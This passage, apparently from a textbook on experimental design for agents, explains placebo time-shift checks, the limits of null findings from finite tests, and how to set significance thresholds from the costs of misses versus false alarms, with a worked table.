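A related check for false alarms moves the recorded actions to other times, which should break their connection with outcomes. The shift must be longer than the period over which the test looks for effects. Jonnalagedda and colleagues' test looked four quarters ahead, and after a shift of one quarter it ranked the expected effects about as well as with the true dates. Its accuracy fell to about chance only with shifts of five quarters or more.

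### What a finite test leaves open

Suppose a button does nothing for its first million presses and opens a door on the next. An agent that stops after a million presses has the same data as one whose button is disconnected. Any finite test could miss an effect that is too small, too late or too rare for it to detect, or that depends on a combination the agent hasn't tried. The agent has to use what it knows about the world, such as how buttons are usually wired, to judge whether such an effect is plausible.

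A finding of no effect should therefore include its limits, such as "At random speeds up to half the maximum, the arm changed this sensor's average by less than 0.1 standard deviations within 60 seconds." Anyone who later runs the arm faster will know that the finding doesn't apply.

### Setting the threshold by cost

The usual 5% threshold doesn't depend on how harmful each kind of error is. Suppose an agent tests 100 variables with 392 trials of each kind, and its actions change ten of the variables by 0.2 standard deviations. The table gives the expected number of errors at three thresholds. In each of the last two columns, the less harmful kind of error counts as 1 and the other counts as 20.

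| Threshold | False alarms | Misses | Total cost if a miss costs 20 | Total cost if a false alarm costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 18 | 0.6 | 31 | 361 |
| 0.05 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 45 | 92 |
| 0.0005 | 0.05 | 7.5 | 150 | 8 |

A loose threshold is best when missing an effect could have serious consequences, such as when a robot might be damaging something, while a strict one is best when each false alarm leads to a major redesign. The choice also depends on how many variables the agent probably affects, because a larger share of the findings will be false alarms if it affects only a few.

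When missed effects and false alarms are both serious, the agent can screen variables at a threshold of 0.2 and retest only the flagged ones on fresh trials. With 784 new trials of each kind and a threshold of 0.05, it would keep about nine of the ten real effects and one false alarm.
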